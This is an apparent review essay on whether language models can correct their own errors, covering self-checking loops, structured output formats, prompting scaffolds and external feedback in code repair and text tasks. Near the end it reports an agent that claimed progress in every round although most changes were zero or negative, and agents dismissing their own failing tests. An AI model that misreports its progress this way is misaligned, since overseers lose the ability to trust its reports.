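The smallest models rarely recovered, while R1 lost only seven to nine points. QwQ recovered much less often when another model had written the opening, and Silver and colleagues think its self-checking depends on a familiar style of text. They acknowledge that the errors they tested may have been unusually easy to spot. An altered number that contradicts the question is easier to catch than a plausible but mistaken method.

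### The same words from a different speaker

Labels in a chat model's input mark whether text comes from the user, the model, a tool or the system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and showed the model an identical copy under a different label, with the same instruction to check the work. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model rejected the claim significantly more often under at least one other label than in its own reasoning, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged it 86.7% of the time when the copy appeared as a stored memory.

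Each combination had only 30 items. The better flagging didn't improve the final answers, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The researchers also chose which claim to copy, so they had already located the error.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports better answers when an instruction is added under a new speaker label, as a user message, than when it is added inline, as part of the model's own text. Its method, UPTURN, uses a small classifier to estimate whether a solution is right. If the solution is probably wrong, a second small network picks a paragraph break at which to cut it. The program keeps the text before the cut, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely.", and has the model continue. Even an empty user message helped. An inline instruction did little better than cutting and continuing with no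 instruction, and it still did worse than a user message after the researchers trained a separate network to choose its cuts.

Across four reasoning models and six mathematics tests, average accuracy was 37.1% for 32 independent solutions and 55.3% for UPTURN, which used 16 solutions with up to 16 reworked. But averaging the accuracy of 32 independent solutions leaves out any benefit of having more attempts to choose from. When the classifier picked one solution per question, which is a fairer comparison, accuracy was 52.0% for independent solutions and 63.0% for UPTURN.

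Much of that advantage depends on a limit of 8,192 tokens per solution, which often cut the models off before they answered. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, plain sampling matched or slightly beat UPTURN in average accuracy for both Qwen3 models, and the advantage for a DeepSeek model shrank from about 30 points to seven. The new message may help largely by getting the model to stop deliberating and answer. For the DeepSeek model, the program started the new reply with an empty thinking block, so the model skipped its usual long reasoning, whereas the inline version left it in the middle of that reasoning.

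UPTURN doesn't use the answer key when it runs, but the researchers trained both of its small networks on whether answers were correct. The classifier made little difference. Average accuracy was still 55.2% when the program reworked every solution, including those the classifier rated correct. The network that chooses where to cut did help, since its cuts led to better results than cutting at random or starting again.

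### Olympiad proofs without an answer key

The hardest result to reconcile with a general need for outside verdicts comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which students write full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write, check and revise its own proofs, with web search, code and all other tools turned off:

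1. The model drafts a solution, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit if it has only a partial result.
2. It reviews and improves the draft.
3. In a separate call, it acts as a grader. It checks every step and lists critical errors and gaps in justification, but must not fix them.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the proof using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
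6. The program accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one for human grading. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

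The fivefold check makes an unreliable verifier less likely to miss a flaw. If each check has an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But it also rejects more sound proofs. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 20% of the time, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of sound proofs pass all five checks, so the loop has to tolerate mistaken complaints and keep revising. Repeating the check doesn't help with a flaw that the model misses every time.

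Problem 6 may have involved such a flaw. Gemini's published attempt depends on a false claim about where tiles can lie, and all three models failed the problem. Huang and Yang don't say in their discussion of the failure whether the verifier accepted that proof. They report from experience that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, but they didn't measure how often it does.

People outside the loop wrote expert knowledge of what makes a proof acceptable into the grading instructions, though nothing about a particular problem. In the first experiments, the researchers also gave Gemini hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later got solutions to both without hints, with more computation. They ran the procedure repeatedly until it produced a correct solution, and they don't report how many runs each problem took.

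The comparison with 32 samples therefore doesn't hold computation equal. Extra computation helped. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement when the second step gave it another allowance to continue, before any verification. They didn't test the pipeline without the verifier, so the effect of checking is hard to separate from the effect of extra computation.

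MathArena addressed some of these doubts by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The competition took place after the code's release, so the developers couldn't have tailored hints to its problems. The model also received no outside feedback on whether its proofs were right. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%. Proofs suit this kind of loop better than bare numerical answers because a checker can examine every step.

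## When does added structure hurt, and do reasoning models still gain from it?

In the olympiad pipeline, Gemini criticised its proofs in its own words. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) instead required the model to put its criticism into a fixed form. The paper tested the open model Qwen3-8B in a Reflexion loop of up to five attempts. The questions came from HotpotQA, each with two relevant paragraphs and eight distracting ones.

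After a failed attempt, the free version of the loop lets the model write a reflection in any form. The structured version requires a record in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a correction rule and one of five error types. The types are looking in the wrong passage, failing to link two facts, inventing a fact, reasoning badly from the right facts, and giving the right answer in the wrong format. The program enforces the record's format through constrained decoding, which sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero at every step.

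The free version solved 50 of 100 questions and the structured version solved 38. The structured version failed 23 questions that the free version had solved and solved 11 that it hadn't, a difference that chance could still explain (p ≈ 0.06). Of the model's 100 first diagnoses, 96 identified the format of its answer as the problem. On 58 of the 62 questions it failed, the model repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts.

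The structured version did worse even though it had an external signal. A program compared every attempt with the true answer and stopped the loop at a match, so CL was 1 in both versions and the difference came entirely from how many wrong answers the model corrected. The smallest model in Mirzaei's tests never triggered a retry, but here the program used the answer key to force retries, and most of them failed.

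Some of the formatting diagnoses were right, though. The model answered "Three" to a question about how many centuries a dwelling was built over, and the program rejected this because the expected answer was "three centuries". With the schema, the model diagnosed a format error, wrote "Three centuries" and passed. With free reflection, it described its answer as correct and wrote "Three" again.

Another question asked which of two bands had more members. In the free version, the first attempt breaks off in mid-sentence, apparently at the limit of 1,024 tokens. That attempt did fail to answer in the required format, but a rule about formatting won't shorten the model's reasoning. In the structured version, the second attempt named the right band and the program still marked it wrong, so the signal was less reliable than you'd expect from an answer key. Both versions had the same checker and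 token limit, however, so these faults can't easily explain why the structured one did worse.

### Choosing questions by the baseline's results

Zhou picked the 100 questions based on the free version's record: 55 that the free version had solved between its second and fifth attempts, and 45 that it had never solved. Selection like this can create a gap between the scores of two equally good methods. Suppose each method has a 40% chance of solving any question, and a researcher picks 55 questions that method A solved in one run and 45 that it didn't. A scores 55% on that run. B should score about 40% on the same questions, and so should A if it tries them again.

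Selection could have favored the free version here only if the 55–45 split contained more successes than that version normally gets on such questions, and the comparison reused the run that Zhou selected from. The paper gives the free version's score as 50, not 55, and doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is reasonably fair if the 50 comes from a new run, but it favors the free version if the 50 comes from the old run with stricter scoring. Zhou also kept the randomness of the outputs low, which reduces the effect of luck on the selection. The experiment is decent evidence that the schema didn't help, but weak evidence that it lowered the score by 12 points.

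### Reasoning and formatting at the same time

Zhou's structured version both asked for a format and enforced it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested these separately, on ordinary questions with no reflection loop. Across six open models, asking for JSON or a similar format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Qwen3-8B, the model Zhou used, lost 6.6 points with the prompt alone and 8.7 with enforcement.

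Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely and then copied its answer into the format in a second call. Letting the model think in a scratchpad before giving the formatted answer also recovered most of the loss on reasoning tasks. The models could evidently solve these problems but did worse when they had to reason and follow a format at the same time.

How much a form lowers accuracy also depends on the model. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models the hardest level of MATH problems with a detailed JSON form to complete. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about 89%. Haiku scored 80.7% with a prose prompt asking for the same content, so the longer instructions accounted for only a small part of the drop.

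Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens. It hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON answers, and it scored 84.0% when the limit was quadrupled. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without ever hitting the limit. Sonnet's apparent immunity is also in doubt, because later reruns of its JSON condition scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service behind the model, since Sonnet's other scores held steady.

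A scaffold can also hurt performance by discarding information. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested one that drops the options from multiple-choice questions when it splits a task into parts. Five models scored 5.5 to 30 points lower with this scaffold. On the same items, a chain-of-thought prompt that kept the options changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

### A template that beat the missing facts

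The "car wash" problem shows structure at its most useful. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this question under six conditions, with 20 trials per condition.

The template was STAR, a format from job interviews. It had the model write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in order. The facts described a user at home with a Honda Civic in the driveway. If the first answer was wrong or unclear, the program sent this follow-up: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

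| Added to the question | Right at first | Corrected after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Expert role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and template | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Role, template, facts and background notes | 20 of 20 | – |

The template did far better than the facts (p = 0.001), though it contains nothing about cars. With the role and template, the Task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The question already implies that the car must travel, and the fixed template makes that information usable by getting the model to write it down before it recommends anything. Extra length doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the expert role alone made responses take almost as long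 and never produced a right answer.

Jo didn't test a plain instruction to think step by step, so the gain may not be specific to STAR. The gain also comes from one question and one model. Jo noticed the question because an interview-coaching product that used the template answered it correctly when other systems didn't, so the question was partly selected for the template's success. This bias is in the opposite direction to the possible bias in Zhou's experiment.

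Wrong answers built on the template appear harder to correct. The model recovered in two of four such cases, compared with 53 of 54 without the template. Jo attributes this to the model having already written an orderly argument for walking, which its later text tends to agree with. Reviewers in Ning and colleagues' tests similarly seemed to anchor on weak drafts. Jo's explanation is plausible, but four answers are far too few to estimate a recovery rate. The challenge also revealed the point the model had missed, so a neutral "Are you sure?" would be a better test of self-correction, as Jo acknowledges.

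### Rewriting without correcting

A loop without a template can get stuck too. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their own answers for ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half of the 144 sequences had no outside information. In the rest, the program supplied one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third round.

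DeVilling mainly measured normalised edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the next, adjusted for length. Without a check, the distance fell from an average of 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In runs with a check, it rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it. DeVilling concludes that self-critique without outside input turns into rephrasing.

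However, edit distance is a poor measure of progress. Changing "The cafeteria has 27 apples." to "The cafeteria has 9 apples." corrects the answer with two edits in a 28-character sentence, a distance of about 0.07, which is below the late-round average. Rewording the original as "There are 27 apples in the cafeteria." gives a much larger distance but leaves the answer wrong. A falling distance can also be a good sign, because a model should stop changing an answer once it is right.

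The rise after a check has the same problem. The check adds new material to the context, and a model that mentions that material will change its text whether or not the answer improves. DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy from the checks.

In a post about the study, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling answers the objection that the models were just settling on the best wording. If they were, accuracy should have risen, but it stayed level or fell slightly. The accuracy result is better evidence than the edit distances, and it agrees with Huang and colleagues' results. But only the arithmetic and code tasks had answers to check, so the result rests on 36 sequences without outside help, all from small 2024 models. DeVilling also says that the study doesn't show that all reflection is useless.

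If the answers themselves stop changing, the rates at which the loop corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones both fall towards zero, and accuracy stays where it was instead of moving towards the limit in the two-rate model. Measuring both rates in each round would show whether this happens.

### Organising or duplicating a model's reasoning

Reasoning models already plan, check and backtrack before they answer, so a scaffold may make them repeat that work. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, with GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, on eight questions about Hotelling markets, an economic model in which rival firms choose where to locate and what to charge. Each model answered every question under five conditions, with three wordings and three repetitions, for 720 answers in total. GPT-5.2 graded them from 0 to 10, and its grades matched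 a person's exactly on 176 of 180 answers.

The table gives the average change from the version with no added instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| State a framework and commit to it before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

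Singh suggests that a scaffold should provide what a model lacks rather than duplicate what it already does. In this view, committing to a framework helps the ordinary model but interferes with the reasoning model's own deliberation, while separate phases organise that deliberation.

The two models responded differently to these instructions (p = 0.040 for commitment and 0.002 for separate phases), but those tests don't show whether either instruction helped. Based on the scores for each question, GPT-5-mini's gain of 0.31 has a p-value of about 0.11 by itself, so it could be chance. The distinction between duplicating and organising is also hard to apply in advance, since both instructions begin by having the model state its principles. Even the version with no added instruction required a JSON answer with fields for derivations and explanations, so every condition contained some structure.

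Singh also claims that separate phases closed GPT-5-mini's gap between naming the right principle and applying it, but most of the gap closed because the model named the right principle less often. Of 27 answers to the relevant questions, the number that named it correctly fell from ten to seven, while the number that applied it correctly rose from five to seven.

The harm from self-attack is better supported. GPT-5-mini's loss of 1.47 points is significant on its own (p = 0.001), and across both models, losses tended to be larger on questions the models had initially answered well. That fits the break-even condition for self-correction.

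### How far do the older gains carry over?

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a much larger comparison of eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests. For eight model configurations without built-in reasoning, five prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points. Plain chain of thought gained 4.4 points and a plan-first prompt gained 4.6. The differences among the five weren't significant, so the way a prompt asked for reasoning hardly mattered.

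For four open configurations with reasoning switched on, none of those five prompts changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Having the model write its own background document lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. The small effect of the five prompts is consistent with CorrectBench, where DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its first answers after intrinsic correction.

Comparisons like these are sensitive to details unrelated to reasoning. One technique had the model write sample questions with answers before its real answer. When the program read the first answer in the reply instead of the last, that technique's measured accuracy changed by more than 30 points. Preet and colleagues gave the closed frontier models only the plain prompt, so their main result doesn't cover those models.

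The baseline has also changed, which is another reason to distrust older gains. Wei and colleagues' model answered the cafeteria problem without any working, but newer models often work through a problem even when the prompt tells them not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the "direct" answer from including reasoning.

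The gain from chain of thought was measured against two baselines. In the requested baseline, the model is told to give only the answer. In the forced baseline, the start of the answer is written for the model, which can then generate at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode off, chain of thought added 2.7 points on MATH-500 over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one.

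A simple formula accounts for most of this difference. Let w be the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens. If the long answers do as well as chain of thought and the short ones do as well as forced answers, then

gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced baseline.

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Written reasoning still helps this model, but prompting for it adds little because the model usually reasons anyway. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers.

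Rigid formats also do less harm to newer models, but the harm has not disappeared. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano when a prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano even gained 7 to 14 points on logic puzzles, apparently because the format led it to work through the clues more reliably. But when the decoder enforced XML, another structured format, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it often wrote a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

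In Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME problems, the detailed JSON form lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.0%. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right (p = 0.09). With extended thinking, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points. Haiku's results differed between the two papers, and Lee and colleagues used simpler forms, which suggests that form length and the token limit matter a good deal.

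Scaffolds don't consistently help weak models and hurt strong ones. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) did find that pattern. With GPT-4o, a prompt with strict constraints scored 97% on a set of 100 word problems, against 93% for plain chain of thought, but with GPT-5 it did worse than plain chain of thought. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, two reasoning prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking and hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *AstroMind* (2026), which tests reasoning about spacecraft behaviour, a scaffold that required models to break down problems and check their own work helped Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 more than Llama-3.

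These exceptions came from planning and physics tasks, where a model must track many constraints. Structured checking also helped Gemini most on Blocksworld, so the task may matter as much as the model's strength. For reasoning models, the older results are most useful as warnings about overloaded formats and needless self-doubt, while the gains from simply asking for reasoning carry over least.

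Scaffolds can still help a reasoning model by making it check something it would otherwise miss. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional work, a prompt told GPT-5 to check its documents rigorously, partly by rendering them as images and inspecting the layout. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and human graders' preference rate for GPT-5's work rose by 5 points. The prompt also gave direct advice, such as avoiding unusual characters, so rendering may not explain all of the improvement. But a rendered page is an external signal, because it shows the model how its file actually looks.

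## When real feedback is available, does its structure matter?

In *GDPval*, rendered pages gave GPT-5 external feedback on its files, but the model still had to find the faults. Many checks give more information, such as a compiler error that identifies the faulty line or a test that prints the expected value. Structure here means what a feedback message from an outside check contains. The JSON form in Zhou's Reflexion experiment instead organised the model's own guesses about why it had failed.

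Suppose a model correctly works out that the cafeteria has 3 apples after lunch, then multiplies by 6 instead of adding 6 and answers 18. Feedback on this answer could go up a ladder of detail:

| Level | Message about the answer 18 |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. |
| Location | The second step is wrong. |
| Observed value | The second step gives 18. |
| Admissible alternatives | The second step should be 3 + 6 or 3 − 6. |
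| Full explanation | The cafeteria bought 6 apples, so add them to the 3 that were left. |

A higher level helps only if it gives the model new information. The observed value adds nothing here because the model wrote the 18 itself. The output of a program the model has never run could be new information.

### The ladder in code repair

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models one attempt to repair each of 572 faulty Python programs. The models always saw the program and a description of what it should do, and only the feedback varied.

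| Feedback | Programs repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Critique by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8 |
| Warnings from a tool that inspects code without running it | 49.2 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1 |
| Test results | 57.9 |
| Critique by a model that had seen the solution | 62.9 |
| All of the above except the first | 63.6 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote both critiques, so the 14-point gap between them comes mainly from access to the solution. Without the solution, a detailed critique did worse than a bare verdict, though the two were about equal on real bugs from public software projects, at 43.4% and 43.5%. A critic that saw the solution could include much of the fix in its critique, so the 62.9% reflects more than a better diagnosis.

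*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache et al., 2026) repeated part of the experiment and again found that test results were the most useful of four kinds of feedback in Python. In Java, GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of 50 logical faults when told only that the code was wrong and 41 when shown test output, not a significant difference. The Java tests mostly checked that some condition was true, so a failure may have revealed little more than that the code was wrong.

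Specific feedback can also reduce the number of attempts needed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that one round of feedback naming the failing tests helped coding agents as much as about three rounds of insisting that something was wrong.

### Four reports of the same invalid command

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested the content of a feedback message separately from its format. A model plans up to four commands in a text game, and their scaffold, VeriHarness, runs the plan. If the plan contains an invalid command, VeriHarness returns the plan with a message about the failure. The model gets four calls in total. Each of the 50 games has three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest.

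In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The researchers compared four messages for failures like this:

- **Raw error:** the number of the invalid command and a notice that the game didn't allow it.
- **Location and value:** the command's position and text, in labelled JSON fields.
- **All three fields in prose:** the position, the text and up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point.
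- **All three fields in JSON:** the same information in labelled fields.

The list of alternatives included "take spork from type 4 chest". With the full JSON message, the model put this command in its next plan and won. The table gives the number of games won out of 50.

| Message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, first call | Qwen, up to four calls | Llama 3.1 8B, first call | Llama, up to four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
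| Raw error | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and value | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| All three in prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| All three in JSON | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

With retries, Qwen won six or seven more games when the feedback left out the alternatives and 26 or 27 more when it included them. Llama won one or two more without them and 22 or 23 more with them. The gain came almost entirely from the content of the feedback, since prose and JSON worked about equally well. Qwen did need fewer calls with JSON (130 against 147).

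Ray and Goyal also conclude that a location without alternatives isn't enough. But their raw error already gave the command's number, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan, so the "location and value" message repeated information the model already had. The comparison is another test of format, so it can't show how much a location helps a model that doesn't have one.

The alternatives added facts about the game, such as which objects were within reach and which wording the game accepted. They also made the task easier, since a short list of valid commands narrows the choices a lot in a two-step quest. When the list was given in prose, the number of Qwen's games ending on an invalid command fell from 35 to two. Qwen still lost 15 games, presumably most of them with valid plans that didn't reach the goal.

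More calls didn't make up for a poor message. On 15 of the games, Qwen won four with the raw error whether it had four calls or eight. The model always chose its most probable next token in these runs, so plain retries had little chance of succeeding by luck. In a separate test with some randomness, the raw error still led to only five or six wins in 20 games, compared with 14 to 16 for the full JSON message.

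### Ten attempts with advice based on the answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice based on the full solution would let models correct almost all their errors. It used nine sets of questions, from trivia to competition mathematics, and tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Each model had up to ten attempts per question, saw its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and stopped once it answered correctly.

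The researchers compared three levels of feedback on the Llama models. The simplest told the solver only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the solver wrote advice to itself after seeing the correct answer and, if one existed, a worked solution. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the advice from the same information. A filter removed the final answer from the advice before the solver's next attempt.

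Better feedback helped considerably. With GPT-4.1 mini's advice, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with bare notices. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every solver levelled off below its ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback successfully. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below their ceilings on the AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA.

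Another model, o4-mini, classified Claude's remaining failures. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver hadn't followed clear and accurate feedback. The label applied to every remaining failure on the AIME, but it can include cases where the solver accepted that a step was wrong but lacked the skill to correct it.

The multiple-choice results are harder to excuse. Even when feedback says only that an answer is wrong, ten attempts are enough to score 100% on four-option questions by elimination, but Maverick scored only 85.9% on GPQA. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues observed that solvers often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

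A short program can prevent some of this. In a follow-up test, the researchers sampled 25 answers per round, discarded any already marked wrong against the answer key, and picked one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose, though not to the ceiling. The scaffold made a real external signal more useful by ensuring that earlier verdicts affected later choices.

The researchers also looked for causes. The popularity of a question's subject and the number of reasoning steps explained little, and different models got stuck on different questions. Confidence was a better predictor. They sampled 50 answers with the feedback in view, grouped the matching ones, and calculated the semantic entropy

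H = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the estimated probability of group C. If all 50 answers match, H is zero. Solvers corrected almost none of their errors when H was near zero, but 40–80% of them when it was high. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that confident answers resist correction. This is partly circular, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback has already failed to use it.

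### Exact reports of every remaining fault

GPT-4.1 mini's advice could itself be wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that problem by using programs that report every remaining fault exactly. They gave 19 models 480 tasks of each of three kinds:

- **Exact length:** write a text with a set number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** include given words, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
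- **Compositional:** write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

After each failed draft, the program might report that the text has 112 words, the target is 100, and the model must delete 12. The model gets up to eight revisions, and it succeeds only if a single draft meets every requirement. These are some of the success rates, in percent.

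| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7 Plus started within three points of each other on exact length, but the same kind of report raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 94 points and Qwen3.7 Plus's by 40. It raised the smallest Qwen model's score by about one point.

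The experiment did not test retries without feedback, but the first-draft scores give a rough limit on how many tasks they could solve. Nine independent drafts by GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed on at most 1 − (1 − 0.052)⁹, or about 38% of tasks, and on fewer if some tasks are harder than others. With the reports, the model clearly solved far more than that. For Qwen3 14B, the same calculation gives 19%, above its actual 15.6%, so exact feedback may have helped it no more than fresh drafts would have.

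Differences in first drafts don't explain the gap between models. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded on 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen on 15.8%.

To measure control directly, the researchers compared each requested change in length with the change the model made. If W(y_t) is the number of words in draft t and N is the target, the error is d_t = W(y_t) − N. If the model then changes the length by a_t words, the next error is

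d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t.

Perfect control means a_t = −d_t. A draft that is 12 words too long needs a change of −12. If the model cuts 20 words, the next draft is 8 words too short.

The researchers gave models the same texts with different length targets and recorded the median change for each request. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for every tested request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were fairly close to the requests, but it succeeded on only 29.6% of exact-length tasks, probably because an edit that is one word off still fails.

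Failed runs also tended to repeat drafts. In 85% of failed exact-length runs, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one, and 55% of these runs ended with three identical drafts in a row. Deleting the earlier drafts and reports, while keeping the latest ones, raised by 42 points the chance that Llama 3.1 8B's next draft would be new. Its final success rate on these stuck cases rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. More rounds didn't help much either. The researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's.

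In the two-rate model, stopping at correct answers takes accuracy towards 100% only if the repair rate, CS, stays above zero. When a loop keeps producing the same draft, CS has fallen to roughly zero. An external signal is therefore not sufficient by itself, although it was very nearly sufficient for the two strongest models on these tasks. Word counts and sentence rules are a narrow test, and a hard proof may require skills that even an exact list of faults can't provide.

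### When to allow another attempt

Extra rounds often achieve little, so a coding agent needs a rule for when to continue. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends allowing another attempt when an outside observation has changed the evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. Suppose an agent decides that a program reading a data file should discard empty fields. Rereading the instructions may reinforce that belief, but a failing test can show that an empty field must keep its place, which gives the next attempt something specific to fix.

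A critique from a second model call meets this rule if the critic adds an observation, for example by running the code. A critic that sees only the same instructions and code doesn't meet it, even if it is a different model, because it makes another inference from the same evidence. Dai and colleagues' results support this, since a critic without the solution helped less than a bare verdict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also found that models reviewing finished code barely beat chance.

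Jarmak cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed progress in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A loop that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted every round, and the work ended 19% worse than its best point.

Jarmak's rule is stricter than the evidence requires, since plain retries can work well with a reliable checker. The rule is easier to justify when attempts take a lot of time or compute, or when the checker is weak. If a test has an independent 5% chance of passing each wrong program, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten wrong programs will pass.

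The source of a failure matters too. Jarmak separates faults in the code from faults in the environment or the test. If a package server is down, the failed run provides little information about the program, and asking the model to repair the code may introduce a bug.

### When the check is wrong

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes two ways a faulty model-written test can mislead a repair loop. The test can miss a bug, which ends the repair too early, or it can expect the wrong value, which can make the model damage correct code. For example, if a test for the cafeteria problem expects 27, a program that correctly returns 9 fails, and the model may keep editing it until it returns 27.

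*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models did worse with incorrect test details than with only a pass or fail label. A model told only that its correct program failed may rewrite it and still get it right, but a false expected value gives the model a specific wrong output to aim for.

An agent that misunderstands a task can put the same misunderstanding into both its code and its tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on software whose requirements change in stages. It found that agents' own tests were least reliable in the stage right after a failed one. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 713 such stages, but only 24.5% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. When their own tests failed, agents usually dismissed the result.

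Professional-looking verifiers can also be faulty. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects found while building and auditing its test suite. It classes 24 as false negatives, where the verifier rejected correct work, and two as false positives, where it accepted incorrect work. The paper recommends working out expected values by hand, because values copied from the program being tested can't reveal its errors.

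Even an answer key can be doubtful. *Feedback Friction* includes an example of resistance to feedback in which Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of high-yield farming. The model repeatedly answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug, although the feedback steered it towards another crop. Histories of the Green Revolution commonly start with Borlaug's wheat programme in Mexico, so it may have been reasonable for the model to keep its answer.

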